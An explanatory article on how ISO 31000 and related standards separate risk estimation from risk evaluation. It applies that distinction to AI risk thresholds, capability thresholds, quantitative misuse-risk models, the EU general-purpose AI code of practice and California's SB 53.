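# Risk estimation and risk evaluation in ISO 31000 and AI risk thresholds

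## What is the difference between estimating a risk and evaluating it?

Estimating a risk means working out how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, in numbers or in words. Evaluating the risk means comparing that estimate with a criterion to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Estimation is part of what international standards call "risk analysis", the broader work of understanding and sizing a risk. They call the comparison with a criterion "risk evaluation".

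The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because developers, researchers and legislators have begun to discuss risk thresholds, which are levels of risk that an AI model should not exceed, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given harm. Applying a threshold requires an estimate of the risk, but the estimate alone doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. AI developers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. These tests supply evidence for risk analysis. In the standards, risk evaluation means comparing the result of that analysis with criteria such as a threshold.

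### ISO 31000 and its vocabulary

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to managing risk. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), offers guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be welcome or unwelcome, so a company whose product might sell far better than planned also faces a risk in this sense. People usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. Likelihood can be a number, such as "1 in 1,000 a year", or a word, such as "rare".

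ISO keeps the wider set of definitions in a companion vocabulary, where risk estimation has become less prominent with each version. In 2002 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, issued the vocabulary as Guide 73. ISO/IEC's *Risk management* (2002) lists risk estimation and risk evaluation as separate terms, and defines risk more narrowly, as the "combination of the probability of an event and its consequence". The EU's cybersecurity agency drew on Guide 73 to define estimation as a process for assigning values to a risk's probability and consequences, according to Fraunhofer's glossary page *Risk Estimation*.

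ISO's *Risk management* (2007), a committee draft of the next version, still had a separate entry for estimation, with a note that estimation "can consider cost, benefits, the concerns of stakeholders" and other variables. Under that note, an analyst could have factored a project's benefits into the estimate of its risk. The draft also blurred the distinction by defining evaluation as a comparison that determines both the level of risk and whether the risk is tolerable.

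ISO Guide 73, as published in 2009, reduces estimation to a note under risk analysis, "Risk analysis includes risk estimation", which InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* reproduces. ISO 31073 replaced the guide in February 2022, and its final draft, ISO's *Risk management* (2021), deletes the note. Risk analysis still involves estimation, because the draft defines it as the "process to comprehend the nature of risk and to determine the level of risk", and determining a level of risk requires assigning some likelihood and some severity to it.

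Risk evaluation compares the estimated risk with risk criteria, which ISO defines as "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated". An organisation can take these criteria from standards, laws, policies and other requirements. A criterion may set a limit, numerical or not, or it may only rank risks by urgency. A risk acceptance criterion specifies when a risk is acceptable, and a risk threshold is an acceptance criterion stated as a level of risk.

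ISO 31000 is under revision. ISO's project page, *Risk management*, lists a third edition at the committee-draft stage, and the Serbian standards institute's page of the same title gives 1 March 2026 as the end of that stage. The new edition will probably stay general, because the working group has decided to keep ISO 31000 as an overarching guidance document in this round, according to a proposal for a further standard on the site of BSI, the British standards body. The same proposal cites a user survey in which 56% of respondents found it difficult or very difficult to implement risk management in their organisations.

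### From criteria to treatment

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 sets out a sequence, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows its own version of it. ISO adds that the process is iterative in practice, so an organisation may repeat it several times.

Under ISO 31000, the organisation first sets risk criteria (clause 6.3.4), specifying how much risk, and of what type, it may or may not take in pursuit of its objectives. The criteria should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views. At this stage the organisation should also decide, among other things, how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to determine the level of risk, and how to account for several risks in combination. ISO calls the criteria "dynamic" and recommends reviewing them continually and amending them where necessary.

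Identification (6.4.2) follows: the organisation finds and describes the risks, including those whose sources lie outside its control.

The next step is analysis (6.4.3), which covers likelihood, the size of the consequences, how well existing controls work, and how confident the analysts are. The clause calls for a level of risk only "where appropriate", and the methods may be qualitative, quantitative or mixed. An analysis can therefore comply fully with ISO 31000 without producing anything comparable with a numerical threshold. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and it advises combining several techniques in such cases.

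Evaluation (6.4.4) means "comparing the results of the risk analysis with the established risk criteria" so as to see where the organisation needs to do more. The comparison can lead to any of five decisions:

- to leave matters as they are and do nothing more;
- to look at options for treating the risk;
- to analyse the risk further, so as to understand it better;
- to keep the existing controls in place;
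- to reconsider the objectives.

The option of stopping the activity appears at the next stage, treatment (6.5), rather than on this list. The organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or not continuing the activity, remove its source, change its likelihood or consequences, share it through contracts or insurance, or retain it by informed decision. It can also increase the risk to pursue an opportunity. After treatment, the organisation decides whether the remaining risk (the "residual risk") is acceptable, and treats it further if not. If no available treatment is good enough, ISO instructs the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review.

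Under ISO 31000, an organisation can find that a risk exceeds its own criterion, fail to reduce it, record this in a register and carry on, while still following the letter of the guidelines. It can also change the criterion. ISO has reasons for allowing this, since the guidelines have to suit a bakery as well as a chemical plant, and a criterion that nobody could revise would soon be out of date. But this leaves the organisation to decide both whether a risk is acceptable and what to do if it isn't. The process doesn't require anyone outside the organisation to agree. Top management is accountable for managing risk, oversight bodies supervise, and the result of an evaluation goes to "appropriate levels of the organization" for validation.

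### Harm to people, and society's values

Product safety has a separate tradition with a narrower idea of risk, which covers only harmful outcomes. ISO and IEC wrote Guide 51 for the committees that draft safety standards, and its current edition is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014). The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It also keeps the older word "estimate" in its definition of risk analysis, which is the use of available information to identify hazards and to estimate the risk.

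Evaluation also has a more specific purpose in Guide 51 than in ISO 31000. Under ISO 31000, it helps an organisation decide where to take more action. Guide 51 uses it to determine whether the risk exceeds tolerable risk, and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. If it does, the guide's procedure is to reduce the risk until it becomes tolerable, with no step for recording an intolerable risk and continuing without reducing it.

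The larger difference between Guide 51 and ISO 31000 is whose values set the limit. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It also allows other considerations, such as what is achievable, what the product has to do, and cost-effectiveness, and it does not explain how a drafting committee should find out what society values. Still, the reference point lies outside the firm. Under ISO 31000, harm to outsiders affects the criteria indirectly, through the organisation's objectives, its legal obligations and the views of stakeholders it consults. When a company's product could injure people who never bought it, a criterion based on the company's values may differ greatly from one based on society's, and each could still be correct under the document its author followed.

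The 2002 edition of Guide 73 dealt with the overlap by deference: for all safety-related matters, ISO/IEC made the Guide 51 definitions apply.

### One estimate under two limits

An invented case shows what the comparison involves. Suppose analysts study a system that could cause a particular kind of fatal accident. Their central estimate of the probability is 5 in 100,000 a year. They are unsure of it, and give a range from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 10,000. Two bodies have set limits for this accident, one at 1 in 10,000 a year and the other at 1 in 100,000. (Aviation and nuclear power have real numerical limits.) With everything restated per 100,000 a year, the results are these:

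| Figure compared | Limit of 10 per 100,000 | Limit of 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range: 1 | passes | exactly at the limit |
| Central estimate: 5 | passes | fails |
| High end of the range: 20 | fails | fails |

The central estimate passes the looser limit but fails the stricter one. The evidence is the same in both columns, so only the criterion can explain the difference. In the first column, the limit is the same throughout, but the result depends on whether one compares the central estimate or the high end with it.

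A criterion that consists only of "1 in 10,000 a year" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which figure has to meet the limit. Even "central estimate" is ambiguous, since it might be a median or a mean. If the analysts thought 1, 5 and 20 equally likely to be the true value, the median would be 5 and the mean about 8.7, which is still below the looser limit of 10 but much closer to it. A body that wants protection against error can use the high end of the range, or it can use the central estimate and require a safety margin between that estimate and the limit. These methods can give different results. An estimate of 5 is below a limit of 10 by a factor of two, but the high end of the range is four times the estimate, so the margin would not cover the analysts' own stated uncertainty.

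The limit also doesn't specify whether it applies to each system or to all of them combined. Ten independent systems at 5 in 100,000 each would pass individually, but their combined yearly probability is roughly 50 in 100,000, five times the looser limit. It is also unclear whether the estimate should describe the risk before safeguards or the residual risk after them. ISO's list of matters to settle when setting criteria covers several of these points, which is a practical argument for settling them before the estimates arrive. Anyone who chooses between the central estimate and the high end after seeing the table above is in effect deciding whether the system passes.

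### Why keep the two apart

Reporting the estimate and the criterion separately lets people who dispute a verdict see whether they disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk is tolerable. A bare statement that the system is "safe enough" would hide this. Suppose two reviewers of the invented system both accept 5 in 100,000 as the probability, but one thinks a society should tolerate no more than 1 in 100,000 and the other would allow 1 in 10,000. They disagree about values, so more accident data will not help them. Better evidence could settle the disagreement if they both accepted the limit of 1 in 10,000, but one trusted the central figure and the other believed the true figure was near 2 in 10,000.

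The other main reason to separate the two steps is that people who want a project to go ahead have a motive to find its risk small, and people who want to stop it have a motive to find it large. If the same discussion produces both the estimate and the verdict, their preferred verdict can influence the estimate. Having people with no stake in the outcome make the estimate, and fixing the criterion beforehand, reduces the opportunity for this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Analysts who know that the limit is 10 also know which estimate would be convenient, so setting the criterion in advance does more to prevent people from moving the limit than from shading the estimate.

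The US National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, made the best-known official case for this distinction in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Critics had accused American regulatory agencies of letting policy preferences influence their findings on toxic chemicals, and one proposed remedy was to move the scientific work to a separate institution. The council's committee divided the work into risk assessment, which characterises the danger to health, and risk management, in which an agency weighs its regulatory options and chooses one. It recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two but advised against housing them in separate organisations, partly because it thought the underlying problem was thin and uncertain science, which reorganisation would not fix.

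The council uses "risk assessment" for the work done before anyone judges whether a risk is acceptable, while ISO uses it for identification, analysis and evaluation, the last of which includes the comparison with criteria. A promise of an "independent risk assessment" could therefore mean an independent estimate of the risk or an independent judgment of whether it is acceptable.

### Does estimation already involve values?

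Philosophers of science have challenged the basis for separating risk estimation from risk evaluation. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science, because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, which Rudner considered an ethical matter. In his example, we would want far more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects.

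Richard Jeffrey's reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) denied the premise that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they can report how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, and leave whoever must act to combine that probability with how serious an error would be. He added that the same hypothesis, such as that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, may bear on a decision to inoculate children and on a decision to inoculate animals, and no single act of acceptance could suit both. ISO divides the work in nearly the same way. The analysts in the invented case report 5 in 100,000 with its range, and both the body with the strict limit and the body with the loose one can use their report.

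Rudner anticipated this move and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This is not very convincing as a point of logic, because a person can hold a degree of confidence without first accepting a theory about it. It is more convincing as a description of how analysts work. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives the detail, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer in laboratory rats. Researchers had to choose a level of statistical significance, which trades false alarms against missed dangers. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver slides showed tumours, and experts who examined the same slides on different occasions disagreed. Someone then had to choose a model to extrapolate the results to low doses, with or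 without a level below which dioxin does no harm. Analysts make these choices before they have a probability to report, and each choice can err towards exaggerating the danger or towards missing it.

The National Research Council conceded much of this in 1983, when its committee recognised that choosing between scientifically plausible inferences is partly a policy decision. The committee wanted agencies to write guidelines for such choices in advance. ISO also acknowledges that differences of opinion, biases, perceptions of risk, judgements, assumptions and exclusions may influence an analysis. It recommends documenting these influences and communicating them to decision makers.

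Jeffrey's reply shows that analysts can leave the final verdict to others, but not that they can produce a number without any view of which errors are worse. In principle, they could avoid needing such a view by assigning probabilities to the possible readings of every borderline slide and to every rival model, then averaging over them all. Nobody does this for more than a few of the choices, and it is hardest for rare, severe and unfamiliar harms, where there is little data to constrain the models.

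Whether the values behind the choice of model affect the result depends on where the limit lies. Suppose the 5 in 100,000 in the invented case came from one reasonable model of the accident, and an equally reasonable but more cautious model gives 2 in 10,000. Against a limit of 1 in 100,000, the system fails on both models, so the choice makes no difference. Against a limit of 1 in 10,000, it passes on the first model and fails on the second. An analyst who picks one model without disclosing the alternative then also decides whether the system passes, so the people responsible for that decision need to see both figures.

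## What kind of criterion is an AI risk threshold?

In the invented case, both bodies had stated how much risk they would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explicitly proposes that AI companies and regulators do the same. It found that companies decided whether to train or release a model without clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that year to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, or by other factors.

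Koessler and colleagues state risk thresholds in terms of likelihood and severity. In their template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold is a predefined ability of the model, such as guiding someone through acquiring a biological weapon, at which the company has to add safety measures. Koessler and colleagues count both kinds of threshold as risk acceptance criteria. They don't count thresholds on the computing power used in training, which they think should only be used to identify models that need a closer look.

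### More principled, harder to apply

Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to harm, whereas a capability threshold may single out a harmless ability. A company can also set risk thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths. If it sets two capability thresholds separately, they may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Like any criterion fixed beforehand, a risk threshold also makes it harder for a company to move the limit later.

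Estimating the risk is the difficult step, because analysts have few past incidents to learn from and must rely on models and expert judgment. They also need knowledge from both companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. To counter the temptation to skew the estimate, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no single person controls the overall estimate.

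They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Setting capability thresholds this way requires a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm and helps find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

The risk threshold should inform the decision without determining it. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds permits more risk than its risk threshold allows, and keep that capability threshold anyway because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This exception is sensible while estimates are poor, but it is so broad that the risk threshold barely constrains a company that distrusts every inconvenient estimate. Such a company has at least written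 down a number, and if it publishes that number, outsiders can compare it with the company's later actions.

### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

Koessler and colleagues take their best-known examples from aviation and nuclear power. They cite a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration document for the rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, they cite the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries that use two limits like this require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is usually called "as low as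 reasonably practicable".

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI, because each applies to a defined harm and a unit of exposure, such as flight-hours, which AI models don't have. Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months would suit the business cycle, but it would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The number also depends on which dangers it covers. US regulators once limited each of three dangers from rocket launches (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total.

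Other industries don't agree on a level either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million a year down to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. A company that promised to match "other safety-critical industries" would still have to choose a level within that range.

Some participants criticised the analogy in a discussion convened by the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD at the 2025 AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they pointed out that frontier systems are new, keep changing and have little incident data, and that their general-purpose nature makes the risks hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

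That reply is only half convincing, because the open-endedness of general-purpose AI is a bigger obstacle than its youth. American engineers produced the Reactor Safety Study in 1975 by breaking reactor accidents down into component failures and assigning each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes the study as an inspiration, but adds that nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant may fail, while nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI.

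### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds but call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to ultimately define them. Setting a threshold means deciding how much to value a life, how to weigh harms against benefits, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model, though most of the people who bear the risk have no say. Their view is closer to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which refers to the values of society, than to ISO 31000, which leaves criteria to the organisation.

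Experts in a later survey wanted a broader group to decide. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in government, business, academia and civil society to respond to 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Scores run from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. On who should set thresholds, the averages were:

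| Who sets the thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The respondents largely agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (1.22). Support was weaker for using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), the core of the 2024 proposal, and respondents split evenly on a strict rule against releasing a system over the limit (0.00). They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

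Schuett co-wrote the 2024 proposal, from which the survey took several definitions. No question directly addressed whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the questionnaire may have implied that they are. The results are therefore better evidence of how experts would want thresholds to work than of whether they want them. One of the 45 participants in a public consultation alongside the survey objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

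### The estimate inside a capability threshold

In a second invented case, a company turns a risk limit into a capability limit. Criminals attempt a certain kind of attack ten times a year and succeed 1% of the time, which gives 0.1 expected successful attacks a year. A regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 0.02 to this figure. If the number of attempts stays at ten, the success rate can rise to 1.2% without exceeding the limit, so the company adopts 1.2% as its capability threshold and tests whether its model raises attackers' success rate above that level.

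| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected successes | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | none |
| Model at the capability threshold | 10 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| The same model, and more attempts | 15 | 1.2% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| More attempts, no gain in success | 15 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the third row, the model also makes attacks cheap enough for criminals to try 15 times a year. The added risk is four times the limit, although the model has not passed the capability threshold and the company's tests were accurate. In the last row, the model doesn't improve the success rate, but the added risk still exceeds the limit. At 15 attempts a year, the added risk would stay within the limit only if attackers succeeded at most 0.8% of the time, which is less often than they did without AI.

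The threshold of 1.2% therefore depends on an estimate that attempts will stay at ten and on a judgment that 0.02 extra successes are tolerable. Neither appears in the threshold, so people who dispute the 1.2% can't tell whether they disagree about the estimate or the judgment.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calculation of this kind for real misuse risks. For each route of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the figure for a world without AI. It adds up the results and adjusts the total by a factor for how the company releases the model. Public access through a company's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the model's weights can count as more, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Two releases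 of the same model, with identical abilities, can therefore fall on opposite sides of a risk limit.

They also start from an uncertain estimate of cybercrime harm, about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased that harm by 1%, it could add anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues describe their own parameter values, such as attack volumes and success rates, as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

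Developers nevertheless use capability thresholds where other industries would state an acceptable level of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes from a literature review that capability thresholds are now the usual form of acceptance criterion for frontier AI. It objects that these thresholds mostly reflect the possibility of harm and often omit external factors such as who the attackers are, which makes it hard to justify or calibrate safeguards. It adds that companies often apply the thresholds without a safety margin.

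The practical argument for capability thresholds is that people can check whether a system has reached them. Participants in the OECD discussion, who included staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), noted that a threshold is useful when someone can assess a system against it, and that governments as well as developers can test capabilities. This is a good reason to use a capability threshold for day-to-day decisions, but it doesn't help with choosing where to set it.

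### Can anyone supply the estimates?

The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The team first estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer simulation drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage in dollars.

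The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. Expected damage fell in the other two, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the estimates treated uncertainty. No single factor drove all the increases.

Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where the two can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If a risk limit fell between the two estimates,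 whether the AI passed would depend on whether human or simulated experts were used.

The models also leave out things that a threshold would have to cover. They assume that attackers get past the AI's safeguards, so they don't estimate residual risk, and they don't account for defenders adapting. The nine scenarios also don't add up to total cyber risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help rank risks and safeguards. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method, with the goal of extending it to biological and other weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, where data is even scarcer.

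Murray also co-wrote the 2026 paper on open problems in risk modelling, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts and describes these limits. Flood modellers can check their predictions against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Most of the models also treat their parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. The models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many of them may in effect give lower bounds, which are poorly suited to setting thresholds.

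If a lower bound on the risk exceeds the threshold, the risk is too high whatever the model left out, so models of this kind could give a regulator grounds to stop a release. They couldn't show that a release was safe, because the total risk may be above the threshold even when the lower bound is below it.

Some researchers want numerical thresholds anyway. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that without numbers nobody can tell when a threshold is getting close, and find that many current thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence. They propose Bayesian networks, which link variables such as an attacker's skill and a target's defences by conditional probabilities and can be updated as evidence arrives. They try out the approach on phishing but don't propose a definitive limit. In a 2025 framework that adapts practice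 from nuclear power and aviation, Siméon Campos and colleagues have the developer first state its risk tolerance, then derive from it the levels of measurable indicators at which it must act. This puts the criterion on record before the tests begin, but the derivation needs the same risk estimates, and an error in them would carry over into every indicator.

### A limit on the pace of progress

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for AI that automates AI research on the observed rate of AI progress rather than on any estimate of harm. Their procedure is to quantify progress, establish the baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They treat this case differently from cyberattacks and biological weapons because it has no single pathway to harm, though it could worsen other risks, such as loss of control over AI systems.

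Even with a perfect measure of progress, the regulator in the second invented case could not estimate risk without knowing how faster progress affects both the success rate and the number of attempts. A limit based on such a measure is closer to the thresholds on computing power that Koessler and colleagues would use only to pick out models for scrutiny. Developers could still use it to know when to stop and build safeguards, which doesn't require an estimate of harm. But someone would then have to decide whether those safeguards were adequate, which requires a view of how much risk remains and how much is acceptable.

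## Do the EU code and California's law separate the estimate from the judgment?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates the estimate from the judgment fairly clearly on paper, while California's law barely does. Neither requires anyone outside the company to set a limit on risk.

The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, covers "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

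### The code as a process

The chapter follows the ISO sequence closely, although it never requires a provider to use ISO 31000:

| Part of the code | What the provider must do | Matching step in ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 2 | Identify the systemic risks | Identification (6.4.2) |
| Measure 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Analysis (6.4.3) |
| Measure 4.1 | Define acceptance criteria | Setting criteria (6.3.4) |
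| Measure 4.1 | Determine whether the risks are acceptable | Evaluation (6.4.4) |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceed only if they are, and otherwise reduce them and reassess | Treatment (6.5) |
| Measure 7.2 | Give written reasons to the EU's AI Office | Recording and reporting (6.7) |

The code is stricter than ISO at two of these steps. ISO calls for a level of risk only "where appropriate", but Measure 3.4 always requires an estimate. A provider may give the estimate in numbers, such as a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact.

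ISO 31000 and the EU code also differ in what happens when a risk is too high. An organisation following ISO 31000 can record the risk and carry on. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a provider may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and determination.

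The provider then reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision. The estimates go in another part of the report, under Measure 7.3, with a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. An official who disagrees with a release can therefore check whether they dispute the size of the risk or how much risk the provider accepted, though the public may see only a summary of the report.

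The code also partly separates the people involved. A company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring risk management, including risk assessments, doesn't also run research or product development. That executive still works for the company but isn't responsible for shipping a product.

### An estimate with no limit beside it

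The separation weakens in Measure 4.1. For each systemic risk, the provider must define measurable "risk tiers", including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must define these tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, but including risk estimates is optional.

A provider can therefore produce the estimate that Measure 3.4 requires and never compare it with a limit. It can't ignore the estimate entirely, because the determination must take the results of the risk analysis into account, and each tier corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk under the code's glossary. But no measure requires the provider to state which estimate would be too high. Suppose a company reports a "moderate" risk of biological attack, finds that its model is below the next capability tier, and calls the risk acceptable. It has followed the steps without disclosing whether it would also have accepted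 a "high" risk.

The code doesn't let a provider replace tiers with another kind of criterion for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A company could not use "no more than 1 in 10,000 a year" as its only criterion for biological attacks, though it could add the figure to a capability tier.

Reaching a tier doesn't mean that the provider has to stop, either. The provider's framework, the document that sets out its criteria, must describe which safeguards each tier requires. Whether the model is acceptable with those safeguards depends on how well they work, which a tier based purely on capability doesn't measure. To address this, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. But the code never defines "acceptable", so the provider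 also decides what counts as acceptable.

Providers must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release, but neither deadline requires them to fix their criteria before they see any test results. They can also revise the criteria later, as long as they record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

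There is a good case for tiers that describe measurable abilities, because the company and the AI Office can both test for them. By contrast, human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold on the added risk in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model. If the code had required companies to state a maximum yearly probability, they would probably have done so, but the figure might have meant very little. The code also requires "state-of-the-art" methods of estimation, so its standard for estimates should rise as the methods improve.

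This justifies relying mainly on capability tiers, but it doesn't justify setting no limit on the estimated risk. Since the estimate may be expressed in words, the limit could be too. A provider could state beforehand that it will not release a model in any tier if its estimated risk after safeguards is "high". This would require no better science than Measure 3.4 already does.

### The safety margin

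When a provider applies its criteria, Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin, and names three sources of uncertainty that the margin has to take into account:

- the sources of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
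- the safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

The code rightly puts the safety margin under the acceptance determination, because how much room to leave for uncertainty depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a judgment about values. The uncertainty of the estimate itself is part of the analysis, and analysts should report it, usually as a range.

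Mixing the estimate with the judgment can also cause a safety margin to be applied twice. In the first invented case, the analysts' central estimate was 5 in 100,000 a year and the looser limit was 10. Suppose the body that set this limit wants a fourfold margin, so it accepts only estimates up to 2.5. If the analysts have already multiplied their figure by four to be careful, without saying so, the system passes only if their real central estimate is about 0.6 or lower. The combined margin is then sixteenfold, which neither the analysts nor the body intended.

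A margin on a capability tier is harder to interpret. In the second invented case, the company set its threshold at a 1.2% success rate for attackers. Acting at 1.1% instead would help if its tests understated the model's abilities, but not if attempts rose from ten to fifteen a year, because that alone takes the added risk over the limit. The code's margin is supposed to allow for changes in the sources of risk, but no margin measured in capability could cover this rise in attempts.

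### California's figures

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains numbers that look like a risk threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

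These figures specify how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how probable it may be. The statute's only words about likelihood are "foreseeable and material", with no number attached. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one that kills 60. Only the second accident is large enough to meet the definition, although the expected deaths are 4 a year for the first model and 0.0006 for the second. That result would be absurd for an acceptance criterion, but it is normal for a definition of which harms a law covers.

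California's SB 53 leaves the criterion to the developer. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a framework. The framework must describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. SB 53 doesn't specifically require an estimate of probability. It also has no equivalent of the EU code's Measure 4.2, so it doesn't require a developer to stop after any particular finding.

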